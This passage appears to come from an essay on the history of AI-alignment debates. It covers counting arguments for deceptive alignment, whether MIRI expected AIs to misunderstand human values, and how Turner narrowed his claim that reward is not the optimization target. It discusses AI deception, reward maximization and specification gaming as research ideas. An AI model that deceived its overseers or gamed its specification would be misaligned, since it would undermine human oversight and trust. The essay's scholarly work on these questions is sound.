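Other participants looked at earlier texts. One noted that people who make counting arguments consistently use terms such as "bits" and "complexity in terms of the world model", which would make no sense if they were counting functions. They allowed that Carlsmith's report might be an exception and called the written arguments very hand-wavy. Another participant made a similar comment and linked to several earlier discussions, but warned that these were not independent of one another and admitted that people might be rationalizing after the fact.

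The 2019 paper that Hubinger co-wrote is better evidence of his earlier views, because it came out almost five years before the dispute. In it, he and his colleagues compared possible goals by description length, which fits what he said in 2024 about the Solomonoff prior. The comparison fits "parameters" less well, because a goal having a short description is different from many network settings producing that goal.

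One critic said it was very frustrating to hear that valid counting arguments existed but were not the well-known ones, and that nobody could link to them. This complaint is fair even where Hubinger's account is accurate, because Belrose and Pope could answer only published arguments, and Carlsmith had published the version they attacked. Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and said there was much more to do to clarify such arguments and maybe debunk them.

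### Did MIRI expect AI to misunderstand human values?

The other dispute began in 2023, when Matthew Barnett published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. GPT-4 seemed to follow instructions and respect moral limits quite well. Barnett asked whether Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger should therefore conclude that aligning an AI's values is easier than they had thought.

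Many readers thought he was saying that MIRI had expected AIs not to understand human values, so he added a note at the top of the essay to deny it. He claimed instead that MIRI had expected it to be hard to write down an explicit function that matches human judgements of value closely enough. A computer can now consult a language model that comes close to matching them. He argued that this matters because an AI could then be aimed at the function itself, which is a simpler target than everything people value.

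A reply on MIRI's behalf quoted an older text, written after Bostrom's book. Its author had argued that humans can understand the evolutionary process that made them without wanting to change their preferences to suit it. Likewise, the author wrote, designers must not only build a system clever enough to work out the intended goals but also make it pursue them. The reply's writer did not think "we've ever said" that making AI smart enough to understand people was an important part of the problem. Another participant said people had spent a decade explaining, almost every two weeks, that the AI will know what you care about but won't care.

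This answers the claim that Barnett had disowned. The old texts give more support to the claim he did make. In a talk, Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect alignment to be hard, and answered with a fable in which programmers specify a utility function wrongly and an AI optimizes it with disastrous results. His essay *Magical Categories* (2008) criticizes the assumption that a machine will easily learn the category its makers have in mind. His 2006 question about tiny smiley faces was also about classification.

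MIRI's defenders had two better replies on this point. One was that Yudkowsky had never expected human values to be extremely complicated. They read him as placing them somewhere between a simple formula and a perfect simulation of human experts, and as arguing against people who hoped for the simple formula. The other was that a function good enough for a chatbot may be far from good enough for a superintelligence that optimizes it as hard as it can, so the required accuracy rises with the AI's ability. If the second reply is right, GPT-4 has not passed the relevant test, but it doesn't follow that MIRI foresaw how well a language model would do on the easier one.

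One participant conceded that views had changed, saying that in 2007 "we" had thought it would be impossible to extract approximate human values safely into a convenient form. They wrote "we" partly because they thought the change was general, and partly to calm the defensive reactions in the comments.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) later made a broader complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They wrote that critics had told them their work would destroy the world, but that there was "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites the AI safety community. If no text represents everyone's view, a defender can always answer that the real argument was a different one, and a critic can always find some text that contains the mistake. Both problems are smaller when a dispute is about what a particular person wrote at a particular time.

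### Telling a refinement from a retreat

A person who says "that is what I meant all along" may be refining an old claim, reporting something they knew but never wrote down, or hiding a change of mind. Four kinds of evidence help tell these apart.

| Evidence | Refinement | Shared but unwritten knowledge | Silent retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated text | A rougher form of the claim | No statement of the claim, but reasoning that needs it | A statement of the opposite |
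| Conclusions | Unchanged | Already consistent with the claim | Changed, or kept on new grounds without comment |
| Research | Continues | Already avoided problems that the claim would rule out | Moves elsewhere without explanation |
| Public correction | Unnecessary | Unnecessary, though writing the claim down would help | Missing |

No single row is decisive. A person can keep a conclusion after one argument for it fails because other arguments still support it, and researchers change topics for many ordinary reasons. Showing that someone silently retreated from a view requires at least an earlier text that contradicts their later claim and the absence of any correction.

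By these tests, neither Ngo nor Turner silently dropped the view that RL yields reward maximizers, since both said openly that they had changed their minds, and Turner gave up a research programme over it. The 2019 authors say they understood the point, and this counts as partly unwritten knowledge because their account of deception depends on it. Chan also describes unwritten knowledge, but only of the formula. Hubinger's account of his counting arguments seems to refine something he stated roughly in 2019, though his "always" covers more than the 2019 text does.

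MIRI staff can cite earlier writing in which they claimed that an AI would understand human values and not care about them. But Yudkowsky did treat specifying those values as harder than it now looks. Soares's 2023 statement that the difficulty had always been making the AI pursue them is therefore the closest any defender comes to dropping an earlier position without saying so. That position was one supporting argument, and MIRI's main conclusion never rested on it alone.

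### Turner's own changes

Turner has mostly been open about changing his views. In November 2022 he publicly corrected his account of what reward does. He also publicly withdrew his remarks about *Reward is enough*. In a later review of his own essay, he wrote that he was less attached to predicting which "shards" (learned motivations) would form, because he now expected the most important AIs to be language models with tools built around them.

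A note dated September 2023, near the top of Turner's essay, limits the essay to model-free policy gradients, so the narrowing is hardly hidden. Branwen mocked the note as a footnote that treats planning as an annoying exception, as though no AGI would ever plan or reason. Turner replied that he was not ignoring planning and that the two of them might be using the phrase "optimization target" differently. A stronger objection than Branwen's is that the narrowed claim may not cover people, who are Turner's main example of learners that don't chase their reward signal. The essay opens its argument with a person going out for pizza, but people plan, at least when they make important decisions, and a commenter who accepted the narrower scope concluded that the claim does not apply to people. Turner announced the narrowing without saying how it affects this evidence.

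To support his claim that the essay was never about specification gaming, Turner points to an exchange with the alignment researcher John Wentworth after it came out. Wentworth criticized Turner's story about training an AI to care about diamonds because Turner had not explained why the AI wouldn't game its specification. Turner did not cite the essay in his reply, and he thinks he would have if it had been relevant, since he is well known for citing it "like, a lot". The exchange is better evidence than memory because it is dated and Turner could not have shaped it to suit a later dispute, but a missing citation is still only a hint. Turner also printed his stricter 2025 conditions beside the 2022 definition of a reward optimizer without remarking on the difference.

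Turner softened the end of his goal-specification claim with less notice. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* preserves the older wording. Its writer agreed with Turner but already wanted to "rephrase and narrow" his claim. In December 2025, Turner listed his essay's claims and presented the softer ending, that reward does not automatically describe the trained AI's values, as what the essay had said. He did not list the change among his mistakes in the same post.

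The edit matters to the dispute over priority because, in the new ending, Turner claims nothing that van Merwijk had denied. They still disagree about the part of the sentence that Turner kept, the claim that reward does not express how good an outcome is.
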